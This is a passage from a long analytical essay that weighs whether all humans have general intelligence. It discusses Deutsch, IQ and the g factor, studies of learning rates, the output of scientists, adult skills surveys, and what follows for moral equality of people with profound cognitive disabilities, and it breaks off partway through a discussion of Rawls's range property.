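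The same is true of much arithmetic. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021), the published version of his paper, Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who gives multiplying ten-digit numbers as a task that overtaxes human working memory. On paper, it takes 100 single-digit multiplications and some addition, which anyone who knows the multiplication table can do. Turing's machine also works in small steps, with one symbol and one state at a time, so no computation has a step too large for a person with paper.

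Understanding an idea may take more than following each step. Someone can check every line of a proof without seeing why the theorem holds, or carry out a computer program by hand without knowing what it is for. If an idea requires a learner to relate six things at once and she can manage only four, patience won't help her. But people often learn to treat several things as one, as a fluent reader sees a word where a beginner sees letters. Mathematicians also work through very long proofs in parts, without ever having the whole in mind. Limited working memory therefore usually makes an idea harder to understand, and makes it impossible only if nobody can find a way to divide or combine the parts.

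Tools that do the thinking for us help less, because a program can solve an equation without improving its user's understanding of it. Deutsch expects that technology will one day speed up human thought and expand our memory, and then the table would no longer matter. Until then, slower learners have to rely on teachers and paper, and they have only one lifetime in which to learn.

### Ability or interest?

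Deutsch thinks that differences in hardware matter very little among ordinary people. In their interview, Patel challenged this with a national survey that put 21 to 24 percent of Americans in the lowest band of literacy. These people could not find the expiry date on a driver's licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Patel asked whether they could explain quantum computing, or could have invented it, if they wanted to.

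Deutsch answered that brain damage can prevent people from learning such things, but that so many people cannot have defective hardware. Their difficulty must be in their software, by which he means what they already know, how they think and what they want to learn. For example, he said that the podcaster Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin, but not enough to do the work of learning it. But some of Deutsch's relatives had to move to a foreign country and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

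Deutsch is right that a literacy survey measures what people have learned, which need not be all they could learn. But his inference from the number of people is weak, because a quarter of the population can learn more slowly than the rest through ordinary variation, without brain damage or any other defect, just as a quarter can be shorter than the rest. His relatives learned languages, which almost everyone can do, so their success is little evidence that everyone could learn quantum theory.

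Patel also asked why people who were merely uninterested would choose the low test scores and low-paid jobs that one would expect of less able people. Deutsch replied that a culture rewards particular abilities, and that people who think in other terms have much more to learn before they can do well in it. That may explain part of the pattern. However, if failure always shows too little interest in learning, no failure could count against the theory. Jacotot's appeal to the will has the same problem.

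Hall goes further. According to the podcast episode *Universality and IQ*, he argues that universality makes everyone equally intelligent and equally able to learn, so that people differ only in how interested they are in the knowledge society values. Universality does not support this conclusion, because two universal computers can run the same programs even if one is a thousand times faster, and two universal explainers could differ just as much. Deutsch's argument allows for differences in speed and memory, and he needs separate evidence to show that they are small.

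### Are humans general at all?

Some critics say that even the best human minds are not general. In December 2025, Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He called our sense of being general an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said humans are bad at chess because we are too slow and have too little memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

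Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he wrote that, in theory, a general system can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, could invent chess, and that someone like Magnus Carlsen could play it so well.

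LeCun's chess example does not refute Hassabis, because a shortage of speed and memory is the sort of limit Hassabis allows for. The weak point in Hassabis's reply is the word "learn". A universal Turing machine can compute anything computable once it has the right program, but a learner has to find that program. Deutsch saw this difficulty when he told Walker that a universal machine comes with almost nothing built in, and that the real problem is to create the knowledge needed to program it. Pinker added that a machine can be universal in theory and still be poorly suited to a task. The chip in a washing machine, for example, may be a universal computer, but it is impractical for playing a modern video game.

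LeCun has a better example, which Yampolskiy quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun says that if a surgeon connected them in a random order, even in infancy, the person would never learn to see as well as others do, because the visual part of the brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points. He is probably right about sight, but the person could still understand what had happened. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so an engineer could use the signals to work out which fibres carry signals from neighbouring points and build a device to put the signals back in order. The example shows that human perception is specialised, but it doesn't settle whether the human ability to explain things is specialised too.

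Yampolskiy argues that humans are not fully general because there are some tasks that no human can learn efficiently without a computer. His examples are estimating what someone's face looks like from a recording of their voice, recovering a password from the sound of typing, and telling from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. AI programs already do all of these to some extent. He suggests testing whether a task is beyond humans by estimating how fast an average person learns it and checking whether 120 years would be enough.

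He is right if being general means being able to learn every task efficiently and without aids. But universality concerns what people can understand in principle, with aids, and many of his examples seem not to count against it. Chollet, whom he quotes at length, says that people cannot handle four dimensions. Nobody can picture them, but students calculate distances in four dimensions by adding one more term to the formula for three. Chollet also says that people looking for the longest route through a set of points do worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest one, but anyone can learn that rule in a minute.

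Yampolskiy also quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who argued that since dogs can smell odours we cannot, there may be thoughts we cannot think. This is possible, although people have understood much about light they cannot see and sounds they cannot hear. Nobody could give an example of an unthinkable thought, so the lack of examples is not evidence for either side.

These objections mostly compare the human species with other possible minds. If no human can picture four dimensions, no person has an advantage over another in that respect. Even if all humans shared the same blind spots, any person could still understand whatever another person can. Yampolskiy's 120-year test is the exception, because it also applies when comparing a slow learner with a fast one. A person who needs 300 years to learn what someone else learns in five fails that test for the same reason that humans fail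 it against computers.

### Generality in degrees

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are known for their warnings about superintelligent AI, argue that human intelligence is general but not universal. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out as evidence that it is general that humans have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than whales in machines they designed. They say it is not universal because nobody can learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of a game.

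Yudkowsky and Soares think generality comes in degrees. The chess computer Deep Blue could not play any other board game. A version of the program that mastered Go could also play excellent chess and Atari video games. It was more general than Deep Blue, but it still could not go out and buy milk. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality or a way to measure it, and they advise asking how much a mind can learn rather than how much it knows.

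They also imagine two people who move to a new town. Alice memorises the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere and could even plan the streets of another town. The example shows how one way of learning can be more general than another, but not that Beth has a capacity Alice lacks, because Alice could buy a map too. If Alice needed ten years to learn to read one, the two would differ in ability as well as in method.

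Deutsch could accept most of this and still insist that there is a jump. He would say that a chess program explains nothing, so we can learn little from its versatility about minds that can explain. Perhaps a mind either can form explanations or can't, and everything built on that ability varies by degree. The evidence from childhood fits that view, but it also fits the view that the ability to explain varies too, and that all ordinary people have a great deal of it.

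A more modest version of Deutsch's conclusion still holds. As far as anyone knows, there is no field of knowledge in which some people can form explanations and other ordinary people can form none. With good teaching, notes and time, most people could understand much more than they do. But some will get further in a lifetime than others could, and Deutsch's claim that unlimited time and memory would remove this difference remains a conjecture. The more modest claim does not depend on that conjecture, and it can be true even if most people would need several lifetimes to catch up with Einstein.

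## What do intelligence tests show about what people share and how far they differ?

Deutsch thinks that inborn differences between ordinary people matter very little, while Galton thought they were enormous. Psychologists have measured differences in intelligence for more than a century, with tests designed to compare people. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) define human intelligence as a person's greatest capacity to achieve a new goal by perceiving and thinking. Testers measure it by giving everyone the same unfamiliar tasks and instructions and marking the answers against an agreed key. They usually leave out questions that everybody answers correctly, because those questions don't help to compare people. The tests therefore contain little of what nearly all adults can do, such as following a conversation or planning a meal, so much of what people share has to be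 studied in other ways.

### What the g factor is

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well in one kind of mental work tended to do well in others. The pattern held for mental tests, school marks and ratings of common sense, as Geary (2025) explains in *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions*. Spearman inferred that all intellectual activity draws on one common function or group of functions.

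Psychologists express the strength of such a tendency as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. If vocabulary and puzzle scores have a correlation of 0.4, people who are well above average in vocabulary will usually be above average in puzzles too. On average, though, they will be only 0.4 times as far above average in puzzles as in vocabulary, measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). If the correlation is 0, a person's vocabulary score can't be used in this way to predict their puzzle score.

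To find the g factor, a researcher gives many people a set of tests and looks for the weighted total of their scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation among them. If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, this total accounts for the following share:

(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.4 between each pair, the g factor accounts for 4.6 / 10, or 46 percent, of the variance in scores. With no correlation it accounts for 10 percent, the same as any single test. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives 40 to 60 percent as the typical range for people. He also reports that g factors from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, so the choice of tests makes little difference. The g factor also predicts how well people do at school and at work. It has very strong support as a description of how people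 differ.

### What g leaves out

A correlation depends only on how far each person's score is from the average. If better schools added 20 marks to everyone's vocabulary score, the average would also rise by 20, so nobody's distance from it would change. Every correlation would stay the same, and so would g. Two populations could therefore have identical g factors even if everyone in one could do far more than anyone in the other.

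Scores have risen in many countries. James Flynn, a political scientist, showed that Americans gained about three IQ points a decade for much of the twentieth century. The average IQ stayed at 100 because publishers kept resetting the scale. A whole population can therefore improve without any change in its average IQ, although the gains varied from test to test and so did not add exactly the same amount to every score.

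If a million copies of Einstein took the tests and all got the same score on each one, nobody would differ from the average, and the correlations would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero. If luck made their scores vary a little, the correlations would be close to zero. Either way, there would be no g factor, although every copy would be extremely intelligent. Borsboom and colleagues (2009) make the general point in *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* that research on differences between people would find nothing in a population whose members were all alike.

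A strong g factor doesn't show that the members of a group are very capable either. Krakauer applied the same method to 19 language models' scores on five benchmarks, and a single factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation. That is far more than in humans, but it doesn't mean the models are more general. Newer models were better than older ones at almost everything, which is enough to make scores on different benchmarks rise together. When he looked only at models from late 2024 onwards, on four benchmarks, the share fell to 64 percent, though he had just four models to compare.

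The g factor is thus different from the general intelligence that the democratising thesis attributes to ordinary people. Someone with a below-average g score can still have general intelligence, and we have to look at what they can learn and solve to find out whether they do.

### Differences between people and the workings of one mind

A pattern across people can be the opposite of the pattern within each of them, so finding g by comparing people does not show that it is a part of each person's mind, more powerful in some than in others. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that coffee makes every individual more neurotic, but that calmer people drink more of it. In a survey, heavy coffee drinkers would then be less neurotic, even though each of them would become calmer by drinking less.

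They also point out that some facts about populations have no meaning for an individual. If genetic differences account for 80 percent of the variation in height, it does not follow that someone two metres tall owes 1.6 metres to their genes. If everyone else died, there would be no variation left to explain, but that person would be just as tall.

Schmiedek and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, tested whether the pattern behind g also appears within individuals, so that a person's good day on one task is also a good day on the others. They gave 101 adults aged 20 to 31 the same nine tasks on about 100 days. The tasks measured speed in comparing things, memory for lists and places, and working memory. They found that g was much less prominent within people than between them, and that the pattern differed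 from one person to the next.

This shows that researchers cannot assume the structure of differences between people is also the structure of an individual's mind. It does not disprove the engine theory, because a person's genes and schooling do not change from day to day. If they cause the differences between people, their effects would not show up in daily ups and downs.

Process overlap theory, which the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, explains g without assuming a single general ability. They argue that every test draws on many mental processes, and that scores correlate because tests share some of them. Some processes are specific to words, numbers or shapes, while others, such as controlling attention and holding information in mind, are useful in many kinds of test. Suppose each test score is the sum of ten independent processes that vary equally among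 people, and any two tests have four of them in common. The correlation between the tests will be 4 / 10, or 0.4, enough to produce the 46 percent in the example above.

In their theory, weakness in the widely shared processes can also limit how well the others work. Someone with a large vocabulary may still fail a verbal problem if they lose track of its parts. On this view, the g factor summarises how well several processes work, much as a price index summarises many prices without causing any of them. Geary also thinks g may be only a summary, in which case two people could get the same score with different strengths and weaknesses.

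Krakauer mentions another explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities help one another grow. For example, a child with a good vocabulary reads more and so learns more about everything else. We can't tell from the correlations alone which of these theories is true. The democratising thesis is compatible with all of them, because they explain why some people score higher than others, and none implies that low scorers lack the capacity to reason.

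### Why 130 is not 30 percent more than 100

The first IQ scores were ratios. A psychologist divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a typical thirteen-year-old had an IQ of 130. This method doesn't work for adults, because nobody knows what it would mean for a 40-year-old to perform like a typical 52-year-old.

Modern tests instead report where someone stands among people of the same age. The publishers set the average at 100 and usually make one standard deviation worth 15 points. An IQ of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98 percent of people's scores. With 24 points per standard deviation, as some tests have used, the same person would have an IQ of 148. With an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the score would be 700. The person's score would be 30, 48 or 40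 percent above average, depending only on the scale the publishers chose.

Similarly, a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. The Kelvin scale allows such ratios because it starts at absolute zero. IQ has no such starting point, so an IQ of 0 would mean a score far below average, not the absence of intelligence.

Even the gaps between scores are hard to interpret. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal because publishers usually fit the scores to a bell curve. Nobody has shown that both steps reflect the same increase in the ability to solve problems. Counting correct answers would not help, because the ratio between two people's totals depends on how many easy questions the examiners include, as with Galton's Cambridge marks.

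### How wide is the human range?

David Wechsler, who created some of the most widely used intelligence tests, tried to avoid the problem by using measures with natural units. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), he collected figures on bodily traits, reaction times, memory span and the output of workers. He left out the most extreme cases and compared the second highest with the second lowest person in each thousand. The ratio was often around two to one and rarely more than three to one. He concluded that people differ much less than we usually think.

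The size of such a ratio depends on what one counts. If one person can repeat ten digits after hearing them once and another can repeat four, the ratio of their memory spans is 2.5. But there are ten billion possible strings of ten digits and only 10,000 of four, so the first person can repeat a million times as many different strings. Both ratios are correct. Wechsler's method also cannot measure how much better one person is than another at finding a proof or understanding a novel, because those abilities have no natural unit.

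AI Impacts disagrees, arguing that the range of human intelligence is wide compared with the range below it. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. The physicist William Shockley found in 1957 that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion.

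These figures also depend on the task. The Putnam ratio is infinite because it divides by zero, but an easier exam would make it finite. A 400-point gap in chess rating means the stronger player should score about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. By the same formula, a 2,000-point gap means 100,000 to one (10 to the fifth power). That is an enormous difference in results, but a modest advantage in skill can be enough to win a contest almost every time.

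AI Impacts says it is unclear how far these gaps reflect a general ability, as opposed to training, motivation or several uncorrelated abilities. It also disputes the inference, made by others, that the range must be narrow because human brains are similar. Runners' bodies are also nearly identical in design, it argues, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

The runners also show that the size of the range does not determine who has a capacity. Someone who takes 16 minutes to cover a mile that a champion runs in four can still cover the distance, but fails if the requirement is to cover it in ten minutes. The ratio between their times is the same under either standard. We therefore cannot conclude from Wechsler's small ratios that everyone has general intelligence, or from the large ratios in chess that beginners lack it.

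### Do people learn at similar rates?

Most IQ tests measure a person's abilities at a single point in time. Kenneth Koedinger and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University instead tracked students' learning as they practiced. According to the university's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, they had hoped to identify fast learners and study their methods. Their 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* covered 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students. The 27 datasets came from online courses, educational games and tutoring programs, from elementary school to university level.

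The researchers estimated two numbers for each student: how much the student knew at the start of practice and how much they improved with each attempt. They measured performance in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A 50 percent chance is 0 on this scale, and an 80 percent chance is about 1.39. Their model treats learning as a straight line:

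log-odds of a correct answer = starting level + learning rate × number of earlier attempts

A typical student began at about 65 percent correct and needed about seven attempts to reach 80 percent. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) restates the results by comparing students at the 25th and 75th percentiles. A student at the 25th percentile in starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts, and one at the 75th needed about four. For learning rate, the student at the 25th percentile needed eight attempts and the one at the 75th needed seven. Koedinger concluded that students reach different levels mainly because they start at different levels and have had different opportunities to learn.

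Other researchers have also found that students learn at similar rates. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, in *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, studied more than 15,000 students on six mathematics topics. Between the top and bottom of the middle half of students, the gap in learning rate was about 4 to 26 percent of the average rate, depending on the topic. All three researchers work for the company that makes the tutoring program the students used. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* reports that university chemistry students' learning curves were almost parallel, even though the students began with very different knowledge.

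There are serious objections to the way these studies measure learning. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, points out that students had already read a text or heard a lecture before they began to practise. A student who understood the lecture at once therefore starts high, and the model counts that as prior knowledge. He compares two students:

| | Correct at the start of practice | Attempts needed to reach 80 percent | Learning rate per attempt |
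|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 75 percent | 3 or 4 | 0.08 |
| Student B | 55 percent | 13 | 0.09 |

Student A may have learned much more from the same lecture, yet the model gives A the slightly lower rate. Skycak, who has taught calculus to young teenagers and develops a learning system, says that students who had mastered the same earlier topics still grasped new ones at very different speeds. His classroom examples are anecdotes, but his point about the lecture is sound. His claim that students at the 75th percentile learned twice as fast as those at the 25th is harder to reconcile with the figures of seven and eight attempts.

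Lee and colleagues found a different problem, which is that the model fitted one straight line to each student, whether they had practised a skill only a few times or hundreds of times. People usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly, so a line through a long series of attempts is flatter than a line through its beginning. Tutoring programs also tend to move students on once they have mastered a skill, so struggling students practise longer.

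To check whether this mattered, they ran the model again using only each student's first ten attempts at each skill. In the 20 datasets where this was possible, the estimated spread in starting knowledge hardly changed, but the estimated spread in learning rates grew by a median of 118 percent. When they separated short series of attempts from long ones in nine datasets, the spread in learning rates was larger in the short series every time, by a median of 233 percent.

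We can illustrate this with their typical figures. In the full data, the average learning rate was about 0.088 and the standard deviation about 0.025, so students one standard deviation above and below the average would learn at rates of 0.113 and 0.063, a ratio of about 1.8. If the standard deviation rises by 118 percent to about 0.055, and the average rises to 0.126 as it did with the shorter series, the rates become 0.181 and 0.071, a ratio of about 2.5. This is only a rough comparison because it combines medians from different datasets, but at that ratio the gap between students would widen over years of study.

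People may differ less in some kinds of learning than in others. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* (2025) reports four experiments in which people picked up sequences of movements without trying to learn them. Everyone learned, and nobody was consistently better than the others. In the same setting, people did differ consistently in working memory and processing speed. Perhaps people are nearly equal in some basic mechanisms of learning and differ more in the deliberate thinking that school requires.

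There is also evidence that some people are consistently better at memorising than others. In a 2018 study by Christopher Zerr and his colleagues, adults learned the English meanings of Lithuanian words, and those who learned the list faster tended to remember more of it later.

The learning studies support the shared-capacity claim because they show that students who start with little knowledge improve through practice. They are weaker evidence that everyone could master an advanced subject. The Hechinger Report's *The myth of the quick learner* drew hope from Koedinger's work that anyone can learn anything with good exercises and some effort. But his students were practising small, separate skills in courses designed for people like them. Nobody tested whether all of them could go on to learn quantum field theory, and it is still disputed whether they learn at nearly the same rate.

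### Precocious children and prolific scientists

The psychologist Julian Stanley began the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. School tests were too easy to tell the most able children apart, so he gave 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, a test for university applicants. In *Who Rises to the Top?* (2013), Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow followed 320 people whose early scores in mathematical or verbal reasoning put them in about the top one in 10,000. By age 38, 44 percent had doctorates, including degrees in medicine and law, compared with about 2 percent of American adults.

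Earlier work from the same study found that even within the top 1 percent, the highest-scoring quarter went on to earn more doctorates and patents than the lowest-scoring quarter. This counts against the idea that ability stops mattering beyond a certain level. However, the children's families had entered them for the test, and many of the children then took accelerated courses, so ability was not their only advantage. The study is strong evidence that early differences predict later achievement, but it compares exceptional people with other able people, so it can't be used to judge whether a typical adult can reason.

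Scientists' output varies even more than their test scores might suggest. In 1926, the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers by chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly 1/*n*² of the number with one. For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because very high values are much more common than under a bell curve.

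*The Best and the Rest* (2012), by Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis, covered more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in 198 samples. A heavy-tailed curve fitted their performance better than a bell curve in 94 percent of the samples. In 2014, James Beck, Adam Beatty and Paul Sackett argued that the choice of measure explained much of this result. O'Boyle and Aguinis had often counted rare successes, such as awards and articles in leading journals. These counts can be heavy-tailed even if ordinary job performance is closer to a bell curve, because most people have no such successes and a few have many.

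Shockley showed how small differences in ability could produce large differences in output. He suggested that publishing a paper requires success at about eight things, including finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a result, writing it up and dealing with criticism. If output is proportional to the product of a person's abilities at all eight, someone who is 50 percent better at each will publish about 26 times as much (1.5 to the eighth power). Reputation widens the gap, because a successful scientist finds it easier to get money, students and attention for the next project.

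A few people can therefore produce much of a field's work even if minds differ only modestly. Losing those people could greatly reduce what the field produces. But people who publish one paper and people who publish 50 have all shown that they can do research.

### What adults can read and calculate

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tested a much more ordinary group of people for its Survey of Adult Skills, published in December 2024. The survey covered about 160,000 people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The tasks resembled everyday ones, such as finding information on a website or working out a quantity from a table.

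On average across the OECD countries, 26 percent of adults scored at or below the lowest level in literacy. At best, they could understand short texts and organised lists with clearly marked information. The share was 25 percent in numeracy, and many of these people struggled with multi-step calculations. It was 29 percent in adaptive problem solving, which requires people to change their approach as a situation changes. About 18 percent were at or below the lowest level in all three.

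These results count against the assumption that an ordinary adult can do whatever an educated professional finds easy. They are better evidence than IQ scores because the survey describes the tasks that people at each level can usually do. If "general intelligence" required multi-step calculation from a written document, a large minority of adults would lack it.

But like the American literacy survey that Patel cited to Deutsch, this one measures only what people have learned. The share of adults with low literacy was several times higher in Chile than in Japan, which differences in schooling explain much more plausibly than a difference in the capacity to learn. Many immigrants also took the test in a language they had learned as adults. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read. Someone who cannot follow a long document may still speak two languages,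 run a household, repair engines and judge whom to trust. The low scores show how far adults' skills fall short of what schools try to teach, but not that those adults lack general intelligence.

### How much of an achievement belongs to one person?

The history of science gives some reason not to credit one person with the whole of an achievement, as people do when they use Einstein as the measure of the human mind. If several people are about to make the same discovery, none of them is indispensable to it. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at the theory of natural selection. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently.

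The sociologist Robert Merton examined whether co-discoverers were all geniuses, using the case of the physicist Lord Kelvin, who made at least 32 discoveries that others also made. About 30 scientists shared in these discoveries, and Merton judged several of them to be talented but not of the highest rank. He concluded that a genius does alone what would otherwise take a considerable number of other scientists. The difference between Kelvin and his colleagues was real, but it was one of amount, because they could make the discoveries too.

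Opportunity also affects who makes discoveries. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and their colleagues linked American patents to tax records and found that children whose parents were in the top 1 percent by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as those whose parents were in the bottom half. Differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap. Even that share need not come from inborn ability, because the scores may themselves reflect opportunity.

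In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule compared exceptionally talented people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those with higher scores tended to publish more mathematics later, so ability mattered even at that level. But among people with the same score, those from poor countries published much less than those from rich ones. Counting great mathematicians is therefore a poor way to estimate how many people could have become one.

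People also build on what earlier generations have left them, which anthropologists call cumulative culture. Esther Herrmann and her colleagues (2007) tested 105 two-year-old children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantity and cause, but much better at learning from others and understanding what they wanted. This suggests that the ability to learn from one another is an early and widely shared human advantage. It doesn't mean that adults reason no better than chimpanzees, since two-year-olds still have years of development ahead.

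Cumulative culture can produce improvements that nobody understands. Maxime Derex and his colleagues (2019) asked people in chains of five to move weights along the spokes of a wheel so that it would roll down a track faster. Each person saw the last two attempts of the person before them. The wheels became faster along the chain because people inherited better attempts, but those at the end were no better than those at the start at explaining what made a wheel fast.

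Scientific theories require more understanding than the wheels did, but they also build on earlier work. Einstein started from James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and for general relativity he used a geometry that Bernhard Riemann had developed in the 1850s. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him find and learn it. Einstein, not Riemann or Grossmann, saw how to use it to explain gravity, but his task would have been far harder if he had needed to invent the geometry first.

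## Does the claim cover every human being, and does moral equality depend on it?

The evidence from tests, courses and surveys comes only from people who could take part. Newborns, people with advanced dementia and people with profound intellectual disability are human too, but they do not have general intelligence. If "all humans" includes them, the claim that all humans have it is false.

Whether the claim covers every human being matters little for comparisons with machines, but it could matter a great deal morally. Most people believe that all humans are morally equal. If they are equal because they are all intelligent, then humans who lack general intelligence are not equal to the rest. Whether that conclusion holds depends on how intelligence is related to consciousness and moral status. Consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling pain or tasting milk. A being has moral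 status if others owe it something for its own sake. A newborn can feel pain without being able to reason, and a machine could conceivably reason without feeling anything.

### The people whom the claim leaves out

Newborns start learning at once. In 1980, the psychologists Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer let babies less than three days old choose between recordings by changing the rhythm of their sucking, and most of them chose their mother's voice over another woman's. But a newborn cannot follow an explanation, use a word or make a plan. *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?* (Arneson, 1999) quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought a full-grown horse or dog was far more rational than a month-old baby.

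The World Health Organization estimated that 57 million people had dementia in 2021. Most of them can still talk and do many things for themselves. People in the last stage of Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, have lost the general intelligence they had for most of their lives. They may speak only a few words or none, fail to recognise their children, and need help to eat and move. Many still respond to touch, music or a familiar voice.

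According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status*, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities defines intellectual disability as serious limitations in both intellectual functioning and the social and practical skills of everyday life. Clinicians also require that it began before adulthood. They usually look for an IQ of about 70 or less. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2 percent of people fall in that range, but some of them manage everyday life well enough not to qualify. In 2011, Pallab Maulik and his colleagues combined 52 studies and estimated that about 1 percent of the population has an intellectual disability.

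An older edition of the American psychiatric manual classed about 85 percent of these people as mildly disabled. Many learn to read, hold jobs and live on their own with some help. They learn in many domains, so the democratising thesis covers them. The same manual classed 1 to 2 percent as profoundly disabled, which would be one or two in every 10,000 people, or roughly a million worldwide. Most people with profound intellectual disability use few or no words and need daily help with eating, washing and staying safe. Some understand gestures or simple instructions and use objects for a purpose. Many enjoy the company of people they know well.

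People easily underestimate them, because many also have difficulty moving, seeing or hearing, and a test that requires speech or pointing will miss what they understand. Similar mistakes happen after brain injuries. In 2006, Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked a woman diagnosed as vegetative to imagine playing tennis. A scan showed activity in the same part of her brain as in healthy volunteers. She had understood the request, although nothing in her behaviour showed it. A lack of response is therefore weak evidence that somebody cannot think, and weaker evidence that they feel nothing.

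The philosopher Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, doubts that anyone can be certain that a human being has the mental capacities of an animal, or that the comparison even makes sense. Jeff McMahan, in *Radical Cognitive Limitation*, replies that a human brain develops gradually from having no mental capacities to having far more than a chimpanzee's. In the seventh month of pregnancy, it supports no self-awareness, no understanding of signs and no reasoning about means and ends, while an adult chimpanzee has some of each. A genetic defect or an injury could permanently stop development at that stage. The person's body might still mature, but her mind would remain below the chimpanzee's in all these respects.

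McMahan's argument makes it very likely that such people exist, but it does not identify any of them. A diagnosis of profound disability is not enough to identify them, because people with that diagnosis differ widely. In a 2018 essay on the history of comparing disabled people to animals, Alice Crary describes how people in Europe and the English-speaking world used the comparison to urge the abuse and killing of disabled people. Philosophers today mostly use it to argue for treating animals better. The comparison's history does not make it false, but it is a strong reason not to draw conclusions about particular people from uncertain evidence.

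### Repairing the word "all"

The simplest fix is to replace "all humans" with "typical adults". The democratising thesis is about ordinary people, so it never needed to cover newborns. But if "typical" just means "having general intelligence", the thesis becomes empty, because anyone who lacked it would count as untypical. A defender can avoid this by stating a share in advance, such as 95 percent of adults. Finding that 10 percent lack general intelligence would then refute the claim. However, the claim would no longer cover everyone, and people who lack general intelligence may reasonably ask what it implies for them.

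One could instead include newborns by counting potential intelligence, since nearly every newborn will be able to reason within a few years. However, having the potential for a capacity differs from having it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out that Jimmy Carter was a potential US president at the age of six, which gave him no right to command the army. Counting potential would also still exclude people who have permanently lost their general intelligence or were born unable to develop it. And if potential counts in babies, we must also count it in machines to be consistent, so a computer that could become generally intelligent after training would already count as generally intelligent before anyone trained it.

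A broader idea of potential includes more people. Matthew Liao proposes that what matters is the genetic basis for moral agency, which most people with profound disabilities have even if something prevented its development. Embryos have it too, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Shelley Kagan appeals to the fact that a disabled person could have had typical human abilities. Liao and Kagan meant these as grounds for moral status, and neither would be credible as a claim about intelligence, because someone who could have developed an ability, such as speaking French, but didn't, does not have it.

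Another option is to make the claim about humans as a kind. "Cats have four legs" is true even though some cats have three, because it describes how cats normally develop. "Humans have general intelligence" is true in the same sense, and this is probably what many people mean by the slogan. But we can't infer from it what any individual can do. A particular patient may lack general intelligence, just as a particular cat may have three legs.

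The remaining option is to lower the threshold until everyone passes. The babies in DeCasper and Fifer's experiment learned which rhythm produced which voice, so a threshold of "can learn something" would include them. It would also include rats and pigeons, which learn to press levers and peck at keys for food. A threshold low enough for nearly every human is therefore too low to be worth calling human-level. Even "can learn something" would exclude an infant born with anencephaly, a condition in which most of the brain is missing.

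"Typical adults" is the best of these repairs for judging machines, because it keeps the standard demanding and the defender only has to say who is typical. It would be a bad choice if moral equality depended on the same standard, because it would exclude some of the most vulnerable people.

### Points inside a circle

The American philosopher John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, faced a similar difficulty. He wanted to base equal rights on a natural capacity, but people seem to have every natural capacity in different degrees. His solution was the range property, a property that everyone within a certain range has equally although they differ inside it. His example is lying inside a circle of radius 1. A point with coordinates *x* and *y* is inside if *x*² + *y*² is less than 1:

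| Point | *x*² + *y*² | Inside the circle? |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | yes |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.72 | yes |
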